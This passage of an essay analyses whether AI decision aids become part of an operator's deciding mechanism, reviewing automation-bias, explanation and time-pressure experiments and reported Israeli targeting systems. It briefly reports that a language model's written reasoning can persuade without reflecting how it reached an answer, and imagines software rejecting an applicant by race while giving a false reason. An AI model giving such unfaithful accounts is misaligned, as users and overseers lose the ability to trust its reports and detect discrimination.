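Vicente and Matute then switched the AI off and had the participants continue alone. In the second experiment, with 198 people, the AI mislabelled samples with 60% dark cells. Participants who had received no warning misclassified about 30% of these samples while the AI was on and about 28% after it was off. With the AI off, they misclassified only about 4% of the mirror-image samples, which it had labelled correctly. The AI could not have been part of the deciding mechanism once it stopped giving labels, so the later errors must have come from the participants' own judgement, which the earlier labels had altered.

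The errors persisted, which shows that a person can make the aid's characteristic mistake without the aid, so we don't need a joint mechanism to explain the mistake when the aid is present. It is still possible, as a defender of the joint reading could argue, that the participants and the AI formed one mechanism at first, and that this changed the participants.

In Shaw and Nave's main result, participants' accuracy rose and fell with the chatbot's. All three explanations predict this, so it is not evidence for a joint mechanism over the other two. A driver who relies on signposts will arrive more often when they are correct than when they are wrong, whether she reads them carefully or follows them out of habit.

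Another reason not to infer a joint mechanism from people following wrong outputs is that, in several of these experiments, no AI system was analysing anything. Pearson and colleagues invented the guidance about faces, and the diagnostic system in Vicente and Matute's experiments was fictitious. Participants followed labels that the experimenters had chosen in advance, with no classifier detecting features, weighing them or selecting an answer. A real operations room does have a classifier, and the work it does may be a reason to count it as part of the mechanism, but the officer's bias doesn't strengthen that reason.

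Participants agreed with wrong guidance about as often when they thought it came from people as when they thought it came from an AI. Hardly anyone would say that following a stranger's tip makes the stranger part of your deciding mechanism, so following an AI's tip to the same extent can't be enough to make the AI part of it either.

To support the joint explanation, we would need evidence of a working division of labour. For example, an officer might concentrate on the kinds of vehicle that the software handles badly, rely on it for the others, and shift her attention when an update changes its weaknesses. We would not expect that pattern from habit or overweighting. Automation bias is closer to a failure of such an arrangement. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes cognitive surrender as happening when the output "supersedes rather than supports the user's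 judgment". The more the output supersedes the officer's judgement, the less she contributes to any mechanism that she and the software might form. If she contributed nothing, that mechanism could not give her guidance control.

### Judging first

If automation bias works by displacing the operator's own judgement, an obvious remedy is to have her judge before she sees the output. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this in a randomised experiment with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. The trainees read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a rationale for each. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished his work. The misleading recommendation was to call on students at random, on the grounds that he was not engaged.

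One group recorded their own answers before they saw the AI's recommendation, and a second group saw the recommendation together with the scenario. Half the recommendations were misleading. In 53.5% of those cases, the first group chose both the plan and the rationale that a panel of experts had endorsed, compared with 37.3% for the second group. The first group also copied the misleading recommendation in full less often, 26% of the time compared with 47%.

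A third group worked without AI, a comparison that the trial with doctors in Pakistan lacked. When the advice was misleading, people who saw it before judging did worse than this group, while those who judged first did about as well. When the advice was good, the two AI groups scored 65% and 66%. That difference was not significant, but Yan warns that the experiment can't show that the two procedures work equally well when the advice is good. People who have committed to an answer might resist correct advice, and a larger study could still find that judging first modestly lowers scores.

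Yan doesn't claim to know why judging first helped. It may have led people to examine the scenario more closely, given them an answer to compare with the recommendation, or made them reluctant to change their minds. In the last case, judging first would protect the officer from wrong labels without making her more responsive to reasons.

### Warnings

An easier measure is to warn people that the AI makes mistakes. In their first experiment, Vicente and Matute told some participants that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct. While the AI was on, participants told about the 20% misclassified 13% of the samples that the AI had labelled wrongly. The figure was 20% for those told about the 80%, and 29% for those given no information. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the risk of error, but they found no significant difference between the two ways of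 stating the figure. The warnings did not seem to make people reject correct labels.

In the second experiment, errors on the affected samples fell from about 30% to 17% with a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The warning also roughly halved errors after the AI was turned off. A third experiment, with 243 people, added a group that never had AI support. The warning again reduced errors somewhat, but people who had used the AI still made more errors than people who had worked alone.

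The warnings may not have worked by correcting the weight people gave to the labels, since the uninformed participants in the first experiment had worked out the error rate quite well on their own. A reminder at the start may have kept the warned participants looking at the cells, which would have stopped a habit from forming.

### Whether a remedy moves the boundary

The effect of a remedy depends on what was wrong. If the officer gave the label too much weight, warning her or having her judge first helps her weigh it better, and the software remains an input. If she was acting from habit, having to judge first may lead her to use her practical reasoning again. That is a larger change, because a different mechanism then produces her approval, and the test for guidance control may have a different result. But both mechanisms are hers, so the change doesn't affect whether the software is part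 of the mechanism.

A remedy could move that boundary only if the software had been part of the mechanism to begin with. A defender of the joint reading might argue that it was, because the software selected the action and the officer went along with it, whereas after the change she selects an action herself and the software confirms or challenges it. If an aid belongs to the mechanism because of the job it does, giving it a smaller job could remove it. The argument is coherent, but the remedy's success doesn't support it, since the input reading predicts the same improvement.

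A rule that the officer must judge first also does not guarantee that she will. In the control condition of *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people who had reviewed an AI-generated plan and draft only had to click "Proceed". The officer has to do more than that to enter a first judgement, but on a busy night she could fill in the box at random, knowing that the label will appear a moment later. Her console would then record two judgements, neither of which she had made by looking at the vehicle.

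## When the operator cannot see the aid's reasons

An operator who judges a case before she sees the output will sometimes disagree with the software. She then has to work out which of them is right, which is hard if the output is a verdict without reasons.

An aid can be "opaque" in several senses. Suppose Herbert, the personnel manager who turned April down, now uses software that ranks applicants. He may not know how the model turns an application into a score. He may not know which considerations affected April's score, such as her grades or her postcode. Or he may not know what values the model's weighting assumes, such as how far experience should make up for a missing qualification.

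He can know some of these things without the others. If the software used a simple points scheme, he could follow every step and see that April lost five points for a gap in her employment. He still might not know whether the designers thought gaps predict poor work or just preferred people who never stop working. If it used a neural network, he might understand none of the calculation but have an accurate list of the facts that counted against her.

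An operator's ignorance of how the model works can't settle where the deciding mechanism ends. Fischer and Ravizza don't require agents to understand how their own mechanisms work, and Herbert doesn't know how his brain recognises that a candidate is nervous. Ignorance of the considerations and values behind the aid's output is a more promising basis for drawing the boundary, because responding to reasons involves picking out considerations and giving them weight.

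### Knowing what one is doing

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people who act on recommendations often need explanations of them in order to be responsible, in the sense of being open to praise or blame. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is directly responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know what she is doing, under the descriptions that matter.
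2. If a system doesn't explain its recommendation, someone who follows it may not be in that position.
3. In many such cases, she would be in that position only if she had an explanation of the considerations that produced the recommendation.
4. So in those cases, a directly responsible operator needs an explanation of that kind.

Their example of a woman turning on a light helps explain the phrase about descriptions. She flicks the switch and, through a freak combination of circumstances, electrocutes her neighbour. She knew that her action was turning on the light, but could not have known that the same action was electrocuting anyone. She is therefore responsible for it only under the description "turning on the light".

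Herbert's software recommends excluding April because it is biased against Black women. An accreditation body has approved the software, and he has good reason to think it is unbiased. He knows he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. He could know this if the software showed him that her race had counted against her. If it showed him instead that it had relied on her college, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the college is historically Black, become suspicious, and check how the software ranked similar applicants.

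That check suggests a weakness in the third premise. Herbert could also resubmit April's application with a different college and postcode and see whether her rank changed. Kozlovski quotes Santoni de Sio's later view that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for dealing with responsibility gaps. But few managers have the time or access to run such experiments, so the premise may hold for most people who use these systems.

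None of this yet helps settle whether the aid is an input to Herbert's deliberation or part of his deciding mechanism. A prejudiced referee might have written "not recommended" about April and given no reason. Herbert would have been just as unable to know that he was discriminating, but nobody would count the referee as part of his deciding mechanism.

### When the operator and the system disagree

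Baum and colleagues add a case in which Herbert reads the top ten applications independently and puts April among the best three. Her excellent grades from Yale, relevant experience and useful foreign language are good but not conclusive reasons for choosing her, and the software leaves her off its shortlist. The software may have a bug or a bias, or it may have detected that applicants with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so Baum and colleagues conclude that his decision will be arbitrary whether he keeps April or drops her. He would have the same problem if he were trying to damage the company by hiring someone unsuitable.

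Baum and colleagues respond to the objection that such disagreements are rare. They argue that the software's recommendation is pointless when it agrees with Herbert or when his own reasons are conclusive, and that in the remaining cases, where it disagrees and his reasons are not conclusive, the missing explanation undermines his responsibility.

Agreement can be useful, so the claim that it is pointless is too strong. Suppose Herbert and the software each classify 80% of applicants correctly as suitable or unsuitable, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right about 94% of the time. Herbert could use that extra confidence to decide which applicants need a second interview.

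In a footnote, Baum and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may also affect control. They cite Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that an agent be able to act for the sufficient reason that favours his action, which Herbert can't do if he has no access to that reason. They don't develop the suggestion, but it bears more directly on the boundary between input and mechanism than anything in their main argument.

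Suppose the software did detect that people like April soon leave, and Herbert followed its unexplained recommendation. That fact affected his decision only through the software, just as facts about the vehicle affected the fully deferential officer's decision only through the label. If the screen had shown that similar applicants usually left within a year, Herbert could have asked whether this mattered for a six-month post, and the fact would then have affected his decision through his own reasoning.

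### Relying on instruments one cannot explain

People rely responsibly on many things they can't explain. A pilot trusts an altimeter she couldn't build, and the watch officer trusts her range finder. If Herbert's software has a good record, it seems unfair to call his decision arbitrary just because he follows the software.

Baum and colleagues partly concede this. They accept that a track record can sometimes make the decision non-arbitrary, but say it doesn't help when the person and the system have equally good records. They add that for some tasks, such as finding the best applicant, it is hard to establish a record at all.

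Both replies are sound within limits. If Herbert and the software are each right 80% of the time, each will be right in half of their disagreements. But if the software were much more accurate than Herbert, it would be right in most of their disagreements, and following it would not be arbitrary. Anyone can check a range finder's accuracy with a tape measure, but a company seldom learns how the people it rejected would have done.

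A good record also does little to rule out discrimination. Suppose the software assesses 1,000 applicants, 40 of them Black women, and makes mistakes about 20 of those 40 and nobody else. It is right 98% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time for Black women. If Herbert disagreed with it about April, he could reasonably follow it without knowing that he was discriminating against her.

So the comparison with instruments answers the charge that Herbert decides arbitrarily, but not the charge that he doesn't know what he is doing. He might learn what he is doing from an explanation of April's rejection, or from separate accuracy figures for each group of applicants, though the figures wouldn't explain any individual recommendation.

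### Explaining a recommendation by its reasons

Baum and colleagues think an explanation should give the system's "motivating reasons". In people, these are the considerations someone acts on, good or bad. In software, they are the information that played a certain role in producing the output, and the software need not be aware of it. Such an explanation would let Herbert find out whether his disagreement with the software's output is about a fact, such as how much experience April has, or about how a fact bears on the decision.

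They illustrate the second possibility with a bribe. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and both Herbert and the software have this information. The software stops counting the Yale degree in April's favour and counts the bribe against her as a sign of poor integrity. Herbert, who is not very scrupulous, also discounts the degree, but he thinks a rich, well-connected family would be an asset to the company.

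If the software reported only that it would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he could not tell whether the bribe had cancelled the value of the degree, counted against her directly, or both. He agrees with the software about the degree but not about the family. Baum and colleagues therefore want explanations to state which facts counted for and against an applicant, which facts cancelled or weakened others, and how strong the reasons were.

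A neural network may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to such a list. Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler model that gives much the same recommendations for similar applicants, and drawing the reasons from that model. This could help Herbert if the approximation is good, but if it is poor, he will be assessing considerations that played no part in the recommendation.

### Values the operator never endorsed

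Herbert might learn every factor that affected the software's output and still follow a decision that doesn't reflect what he cares about. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. It occurs when a tool's built-in values significantly influence a user's decision and the user has not endorsed those values as their own.

Susan, a recruiter, tries to achieve gender balance and diversity, though she occasionally puts team spirit or specialist skills first. She likes applicants with a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. She understands her ranking software fairly well, but she doesn't know exactly how it weighs experience against other skills, or what it does with an applicant's stated commitment to diversity.

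Suppose one applicant has ten years' experience, while another has four years' experience and a rare skill. The software awards one point for each year and four for the skill, so the first applicant wins by 10 to 8. Susan would have given the skill eight points, and the second applicant would have won by 12 to 10. Her ranking and the software's use the same facts, and an audit could find no error in either. Yet if she follows the software's ranking, she is choosing by the designers' view of what matters in an employee.

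Zeiser thinks the gap remains even if the software's values happen to match Susan's, because she had no insight into them. When Susan works alone, a change in her values changes whom she chooses, even though she probably couldn't say exactly how she weighs things. If she simply follows the software, her choice changes with its weights, even if her own values stay the same.

The gap does not show whether the software is part of her deciding mechanism. On the input reading, she has accepted advice that contains someone else's priorities. On the joint reading, those priorities are inside the mechanism but are not yet hers, like the preferences Mary's surgeon implanted.

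### Descriptive aids and Zeiser's remedies

A prescriptive aid has to assume an aim, a set of acceptable means and some way of weighing the drawbacks. Zeiser notes that the aim usually seems obvious in medicine but may be controversial near the end of a patient's life. Descriptive aids seem safer, because a doctor who learns that a mole may be cancerous still has to decide what to do about it.

Zeiser extends his worry to descriptive aids because producing information also involves value judgements. Developers set the threshold for the label "hostile", and they also decide what to measure, which data to collect and what standard of fairness to apply. A court's software might rate a defendant as having a high risk of reoffending when it is really predicting any new arrest, including one for shoplifting. A judge concerned only about violence could easily mistake that score for the risk of a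 violent crime.

Zeiser also argues that how people handle evidence reveals something about their character. A careful doctor wants to be fairly sure before she acts, and she checks that a test works for all her patients. He cites a study in which commercial software for classifying gender from photographs made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women, largely because of unrepresentative training data. Someone who uses such software leaves part of the checking to its developers, who may be less careful than she is.

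But doctors also rely on laboratory tests and published trials, where other people have decided how much evidence is enough. Zeiser accepts this, but answers that developers of machine-learning systems often rely on unformalised, intuitive judgements. That seems to be a difference of degree at most, since human radiologists have unwritten habits too. If other people's standards always created a serious gap when they shaped the evidence, hardly any decision would belong to the person who made it. Zeiser himself treats attributability as a matter of degree and leaves open when a gap is a problem. His point is most convincing when the hidden judgement is large and the operator would reject it, as the judge would.

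Zeiser considers three remedies. One is to rely on descriptive aids, which leaves these hidden judgements in place. Another is to show people the values in a system so that they can endorse them. Current methods of explanation do this only partly. A heat map, for example, shows which region of a scan affected the output, but the doctor still has to judge whether that region should have mattered. Zeiser would prefer models that people can interpret from the outset. Even with these, Susan might see the software's values clearly and disagree with them.

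His remaining remedy, letting her adjust the software to her own values, seems the most promising of the three. If she tells it to give eight points for a rare skill, she has done the weighing and the software only applies it, as with Williamson's umbrella rule. The benefit shrinks if the software predicts her preferences from data about her, because she must then find out what it predicted before she can endorse the prediction.

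Adjustable weights have drawbacks too. Susan puts team spirit first only occasionally, depending on the team, and a fixed weight couldn't capture that variation. She also hires on behalf of a company, which may not want its recruiters' rankings to reflect different priorities.

### When the reasons allow either answer

Even an operator who could see and endorse every value in the system might face cases where the reasons don't settle what to do. Kozlovski discusses such cases of reasons underdetermination and thinks they are common. In an example he takes from Raz, someone has to choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but they aren't exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, and it usually wouldn't.

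Suppose a hospital has one donated organ and two suitable patients. One has waited longer, and the other has young children and a somewhat better chance of recovery. The doctor could reasonably choose either. Her software scores the first patient at 71.3 and the second at 70.9, and recommends the first. This recommendation depends on the exact weight the designers gave to waiting time. A slightly lower weight would have been just as defensible, and the software would then have recommended the second patient.

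Kozlovski argues that reason explanations don't solve this. In his example, a meal planner picks a banana over a pear for dessert and gives the banana's creaminess as its reason. The user asks whether creaminess is better than sweetness. Creaminess isn't better, and the planner can only repeat that the banana is creamy. Similarly, the doctor could tell the second patient that the first had waited longer, but she couldn't explain why the longer wait outweighed his children and better prospects.

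Kozlovski also doubts that reasons always have the precise strengths that Baum and colleagues want explanations to include. Waiting time and having young children, for example, share no common unit, so the numbers assigned to them may reflect only the designers' need for numbers. And if a system uses thousands of variables, there may be no short list of reasons that mattered most. Kozlovski accepts that a reason explanation may still be enough for accountability, because it can show that the decision did not rest on bad reasons. But it does less to help the doctor justify the decision or make it her own.

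The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that people faced with such options can commit themselves to one, and that doing so shapes who they are. A doctor who follows the recommendation may lose that opportunity without noticing. Kozlovski fears that the doctor will be reluctant to challenge a recommendation that looks reasonable, and when both options are reasonable, either recommendation will. One proposal is that systems should make no recommendation in these cases, but that would make them much less useful if the cases are common. A system could instead tell the doctor that both patients are acceptable choices and leave the decision to her.

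This gives the joint reading some support. When the reasons favour one patient, we can describe the software as reporting which one they favour. Here they favour neither, so the software has selected a patient, and selecting is one of the functions that might make an aid part of the mechanism. But a doctor who knew that the reasons were balanced could use the software as she would use a coin, to choose between the patients. When the software is opaque, its output looks the same to her whether or not the reasons favoured one patient, so she may never realise that there was a choice left for her to make.

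### Whether explanations improve reliance

Baum and colleagues' argument is about what a person can learn from an explanation. Recent experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people use explanations well.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a large benefit on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants saw an AI system's answer either on its own or with one of three kinds of support:

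| What participants saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer with expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer with language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions. Participants who read the language model's explanations therefore did better than the AI alone, while the other three groups would have scored higher by copying its answers. Even the most successful group corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

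In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants judged the prices of used cars with advice that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made their decisions more accurate, but also made them more likely to follow the advice whether or not it was correct. Because most of the advice was correct, participants could become more accurate by following it more often, without getting better at recognising its mistakes.

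The advice combined one assessment based on photographs of the car with another based on its specifications, and some participants could see both. Participants who saw that the two agreed followed the advice more often, whether or not it was correct. Seeing the two disagree did not change what people did. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether the assessments agreed or not. It was reasonable to be reassured by agreement, since two sources that agree are usually more likely to be right. Still, seeing more of how the system had reached its advice made people more compliant without making them better at spotting its errors.

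Explanations designed to persuade may be worse than neutral ones or none at all. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that they did not meaningfully improve average accuracy. They increased participants' reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, and fewer participants outperformed the AI than when they saw its predictions alone or with a neutral explanation.

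Differences between the tasks may explain some of the conflict. An LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument about it, whereas a claim about what a car is worth is harder to check. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that reliance depends more on whether people can verify a claim themselves than on whether they get an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly distinguishes between reducing overreliance by getting people to consider the evidence for themselves and reducing it by helping them understand the system. A good explanation may have done both on the LSAT questions.

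It also matters whether the explanation describes how the system actually reached its answer. Kozlovski cites a warning that a language model's written reasoning can be convincing without doing so. This hardly matters for an LSAT question, because a sound argument is sound wherever it came from, but it would matter a great deal to April. If the software rejected her because of her race but gave the reason as "insufficient experience", Herbert could check her experience, find it a little short, and reject her for a reason he had properly weighed. The explanation would make him less likely to discover the discrimination.

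### Whether opacity moves the boundary

A defender of the joint reading can argue that Herbert's own reasoning can't respond to considerations he can't see. So if his decision does respond to them, it must do so through the software, which is therefore part of the deciding mechanism.

Hiding the reasons for a recommendation isn't enough to make its source part of the deciding mechanism. Suppose a colleague with excellent judgement tells Herbert not to hire April and says he isn't free to explain why, because he learned something about her in confidence. Herbert trusts him and follows the advice. The colleague is still an adviser, even though Herbert doesn't know what the consideration was or how much weight it deserved, and it affected his decision only through his colleague.

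A source can also be part of the deciding mechanism when its reasons are visible. Herbert could use a printed score sheet that shows every weight, add up the points and always appoint the highest scorer. If weighing and selecting make something part of a mechanism, the sheet qualifies as much as any neural network does. Herbert's hunches about people are part of how he decides even when he can't explain them.

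Opacity by itself therefore shows only that the operator has a defective input, one she can't properly assess. On the joint reading, it mostly makes ownership harder. On Fischer's account, taking responsibility for a mechanism requires beliefs about one's own agency that fit the evidence. Susan may sincerely believe that she hires for diversity while software that gives diversity almost no weight determines whom she hires. If that software is part of her deciding mechanism, she is wrong about what her choices respond to, and it is doubtful that she has taken responsibility for the mechanism.

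## Time pressure and targeting aids

An explanation helps an operator only if she has time to read it. Suppose a watch officer's console lists its reasons for recommending a strike on a vehicle, and the video feed is clear enough for her to check them, but the vehicle will reach a friendly position in fifteen seconds. She reads "strike recommended", glances at the feed and approves. With two more minutes, she would have noticed a child at the rear window and refused.

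### Deliberation that never took place

On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, whether the officer had control of the approval depends only on the mechanism that actually produced it. Her superiors might point out that she reasons carefully when nobody rushes her, but that isn't evidence of control here, because she never had the two minutes of careful looking. For the same reason, the commander who stood ready to press the button couldn't take away her control, since he did nothing and so wasn't part of the mechanism.

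Fast decisions can still respond to reasons. An experienced nurse sees at a glance that a patient has stopped breathing, and the officer might reliably spot a large red cross just as quickly. But she can't learn at a glance that the van belongs to a clinic if finding that out takes a phone call. Haste limits which reasons she can recognise, so the harm it does depends on which reasons are present. In this case the reason was the presence of a child, whom she needed more time to see.

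It seems better to hold the time limit fixed when we apply the test. The glance and the long look may be the same kind of mechanism, since both are ordinary practical reasoning, and that would seem to let us imagine her with two minutes to spare, in which case she passes. But the test is supposed to vary the reasons for and against the strike, and an extra minute is not one of those reasons. We wouldn't assess a drunk driver's responsiveness by imagining him sober. If we let the time vary, every rushed decision would get credit for the responsiveness of an unhurried one.

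If she set the time limit herself, she has to answer for that choice, but she has no such choice to answer for when somebody else sets the pace. For example, if the vehicle had been parked with nobody near it, she could have looked for longer, and the decision whether to do so may have been hers.

### Experiments with a clock

Researchers usually create time pressure by showing the evidence briefly or setting a deadline for the answer. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) limited the viewing time in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. Their 129 participants saw 78 pairs of faces, each for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, and judged whether each pair showed the same person. After the faces disappeared, participants gave an initial answer, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer. The system was correct on 92.3% of the pairs, and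 participants were told this. The figures below for unaided performance are calculated from the averages reported in the paper.

| Viewing time | Accuracy before seeing the verdict | Accuracy after | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The aid improved accuracy significantly more after 2 seconds of viewing than after 10, though at every viewing time people did worse than the system would have alone. Participants also changed more answers when they had seen less. This is weaker evidence of growing reliance than the paper's title suggests, because people who have seen a pair for only 2 seconds make more mistakes, so a good aid disagrees with them more often. For every 100 initial mistakes, participants changed about 48 answers after 2 seconds and about 46 after 10. They seem to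 have followed the aid about as readily in both conditions, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge that participants had more opportunity to do so after 2 seconds.

When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell between participants' first and final answers by 44% of its initial level with 2 seconds of viewing, 45% with 5 and 31% with 10. The difference between viewing times was not statistically significant, but the aid made only two errors at each, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier version used a different set of faces, which participants matched unexpectedly well without help. Its results were in the same direction and were also not significant.

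The experiment limited how long participants could look at the faces, but Hua and colleagues describe no deadline for answering, so participants could apparently think for as long as they liked after the faces disappeared. Their situation was closer to that of an officer on a dark night than to that of one with fifteen seconds to act. They also seem to have weighed the system's answers. When the system was right, participants switched to its answer on 30% of the pairs where their first answer had been a guess, but on only 7% of those where they had felt definite.

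An experiment with a countdown comes closer to the officer's situation. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. In each round, half the images had a 10-second countdown, and the interface restricted what participants could do once it ran out.

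Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold can mislead a doctor. Participants whose first estimate was on the correct side followed a wrong AI estimate to the other side in 19 of 280 aided estimates (about 7%) made with a countdown, and in the same number made without one. The countdown raised average reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it). At those averages, a pathologist who first thought 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would settle on about 31% with the countdown and 30% without it.

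The harmful switches missed the truth by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 without it. Each average comes from 19 cases, so the difference could be due to chance. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so ordinary changes of mind over two weeks may account for some of the switches. The AI reduced the average error both with and without time pressure.

Earlier findings conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced reliance. Hua and colleagues mention an experiment in which people with an automated aid searched medical X-rays less when they were hurried. That result is the most relevant to the officer because it concerns what people did before they answered. An average shift towards the AI doesn't show whether a hurried pathologist weighed its estimate as usual or stopped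 examining the cells. To find out, researchers would have to keep the AI's estimate the same, change the tissue, and see whether people noticed as often in ten seconds as they did without time pressure.

### Advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) examined simulated decisions to use force, which face matching and cell counting do not involve. It reports two simulations of drone strikes, with 135 participants in the first and 423 in the second. On each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said whether the target was enemy or civilian, a robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot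 had introduced itself as fallible, and its answers were random.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Accuracy on these trials fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. Participants were less likely to reverse their answer when they had first identified civilians than when they had identified enemies. Those who reversed had felt less sure of their first answer than those who didn't.

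Haste in deciding can't explain why participants followed the robot, because the final image stayed on the screen for as long as they wanted. But the earlier images had flashed past quickly, and participants were unsure what they remembered. In the second experiment, they also rated the robot's ability at the task well above their own. Following it would have been reasonable if it had been that good. Their mistake was to assume it was without having seen any record of its accuracy.

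The first experiment also allows a rough version of the facts test, which holds an aid's output fixed and checks whether the facts still make a difference. Its figures imply that when the aid disagreed with them, participants reversed about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their incorrect ones, so their own perception still had some influence on their decisions. The accuracy figures for the second experiment suggest the opposite pattern, although Holbrook and colleagues report the same tendency there. The participants were not soldiers, and the task was nothing like real target identification, as Holbrook and colleagues stress.

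In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human as their adviser. They then used a five-point scale to choose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. Their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The same adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original answer.

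After receiving advice, 49% of the cadets advised by the robot changed their answers, as did 48% of those advised by the human. No cadets answered a second time without advice, so some might have changed their answers anyway. The result still matters for prescriptive aids because the advice contained no new information about the war and only told the cadets what to prioritise, so the change was in how they weighed the lives at stake. As with the guidance about faces, human advice had much the same effect, so the result doesn't favour the joint reading.

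### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known claims about hurried approval of AI-generated targets concern Israel's war in Gaza. In November 2023, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published *‘A mass assassination factory’*, which drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. It described a system called Habsora, or the Gospel, that can "generate" targets almost automatically and much faster than people could before. In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* described a second system, which marked individuals as suspected militants.

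The Israel Defense Forces, or IDF, answered the claims about Lavender in a written reply to the *Guardian*, which had published its own version of the story. The two accounts differ as follows:

| | Anonymous Israeli sources | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | An AI system that marked up to 37,000 people as suspects | A database that cross-references intelligence sources |
| What the names are for | Officers had sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists | The database is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack |
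| Who checks them | Officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" | Analysts must verify each target independently |
| Harm to civilians | The army applied permissive limits | Each strike requires its own assessment of expected harm |

The figure of 20 seconds comes from one source, who, according to the report quoted by Longreads (2024), normally spent about that long on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Fortune (2024) relays claims that Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 and was about 90% accurate. Another officer told the *Guardian* that he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", as quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. Sources also told the *Guardian* that several people used to discuss each target before a legal adviser signed it off, and that after the Hamas attack of 7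 October 2023 their superiors demanded targets faster.

The sources' account is partly compatible with the IDF's reply. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, also finds this. The IDF describes what its directives require of analysts, while the sources describe what they and their colleagues did. An officer under pressure can spend 20 seconds on a target even if a directive requires independent verification. But one officer's habit doesn't establish how the whole army worked, and he may not know what analysts had checked before the file reached him.

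The IDF denies using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one, but the sources say Lavender did exactly that. The denial is somewhat hard to reconcile with the IDF's earlier statements, although those concerned the Gospel, and a tool that finds buildings or rocket launchers need not make predictions about people. In a November 2023 statement quoted by an article in the AI Incident Database, the IDF acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the military's claim that the Gospel helped it identify enemy combatants and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

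*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. It still concludes that the evidence suggests the IDF's use of AI served speed more than accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. If that is right, the tools would be a poor basis for approval at any speed, but the finding doesn't show how long anyone spent checking their output.

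### From nomination to approval

Targeting has several stages, and an aid can do a different job at each. Suppose a shopkeeper buys a second-hand phone that a fighter used until last year. Software detects that the phone has been in contact with other fighters, gives the shopkeeper a high score and puts him on a list. An analyst checks the entry, a tracking system reports when he is at home, and a commander approves a strike on the house.

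At the nomination stage, the function test distinguishes software that analyses information from software that selects an action. A database that cross-references sources, which is how the IDF describes Lavender, analyses information and so counts as an input. A system that scores people and lists everyone above a threshold doesn't order a strike, but it selects the candidates for one. Much also depends on use, since an army could treat the same list as leads to investigate or as targets to approve. The dispute about Lavender is largely about which of these happened.

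The American military's Project Maven, which began in 2017 by applying machine learning to drone footage, started with an earlier step in targeting. Software that draws a box around a truck only finds something for an analyst to examine. If officers could ask a language model which of forty trucks to strike first, the model would also be selecting targets. It could also give fluent reasons for its choice, and an officer with 20 seconds might have time to read them all but not to check any.

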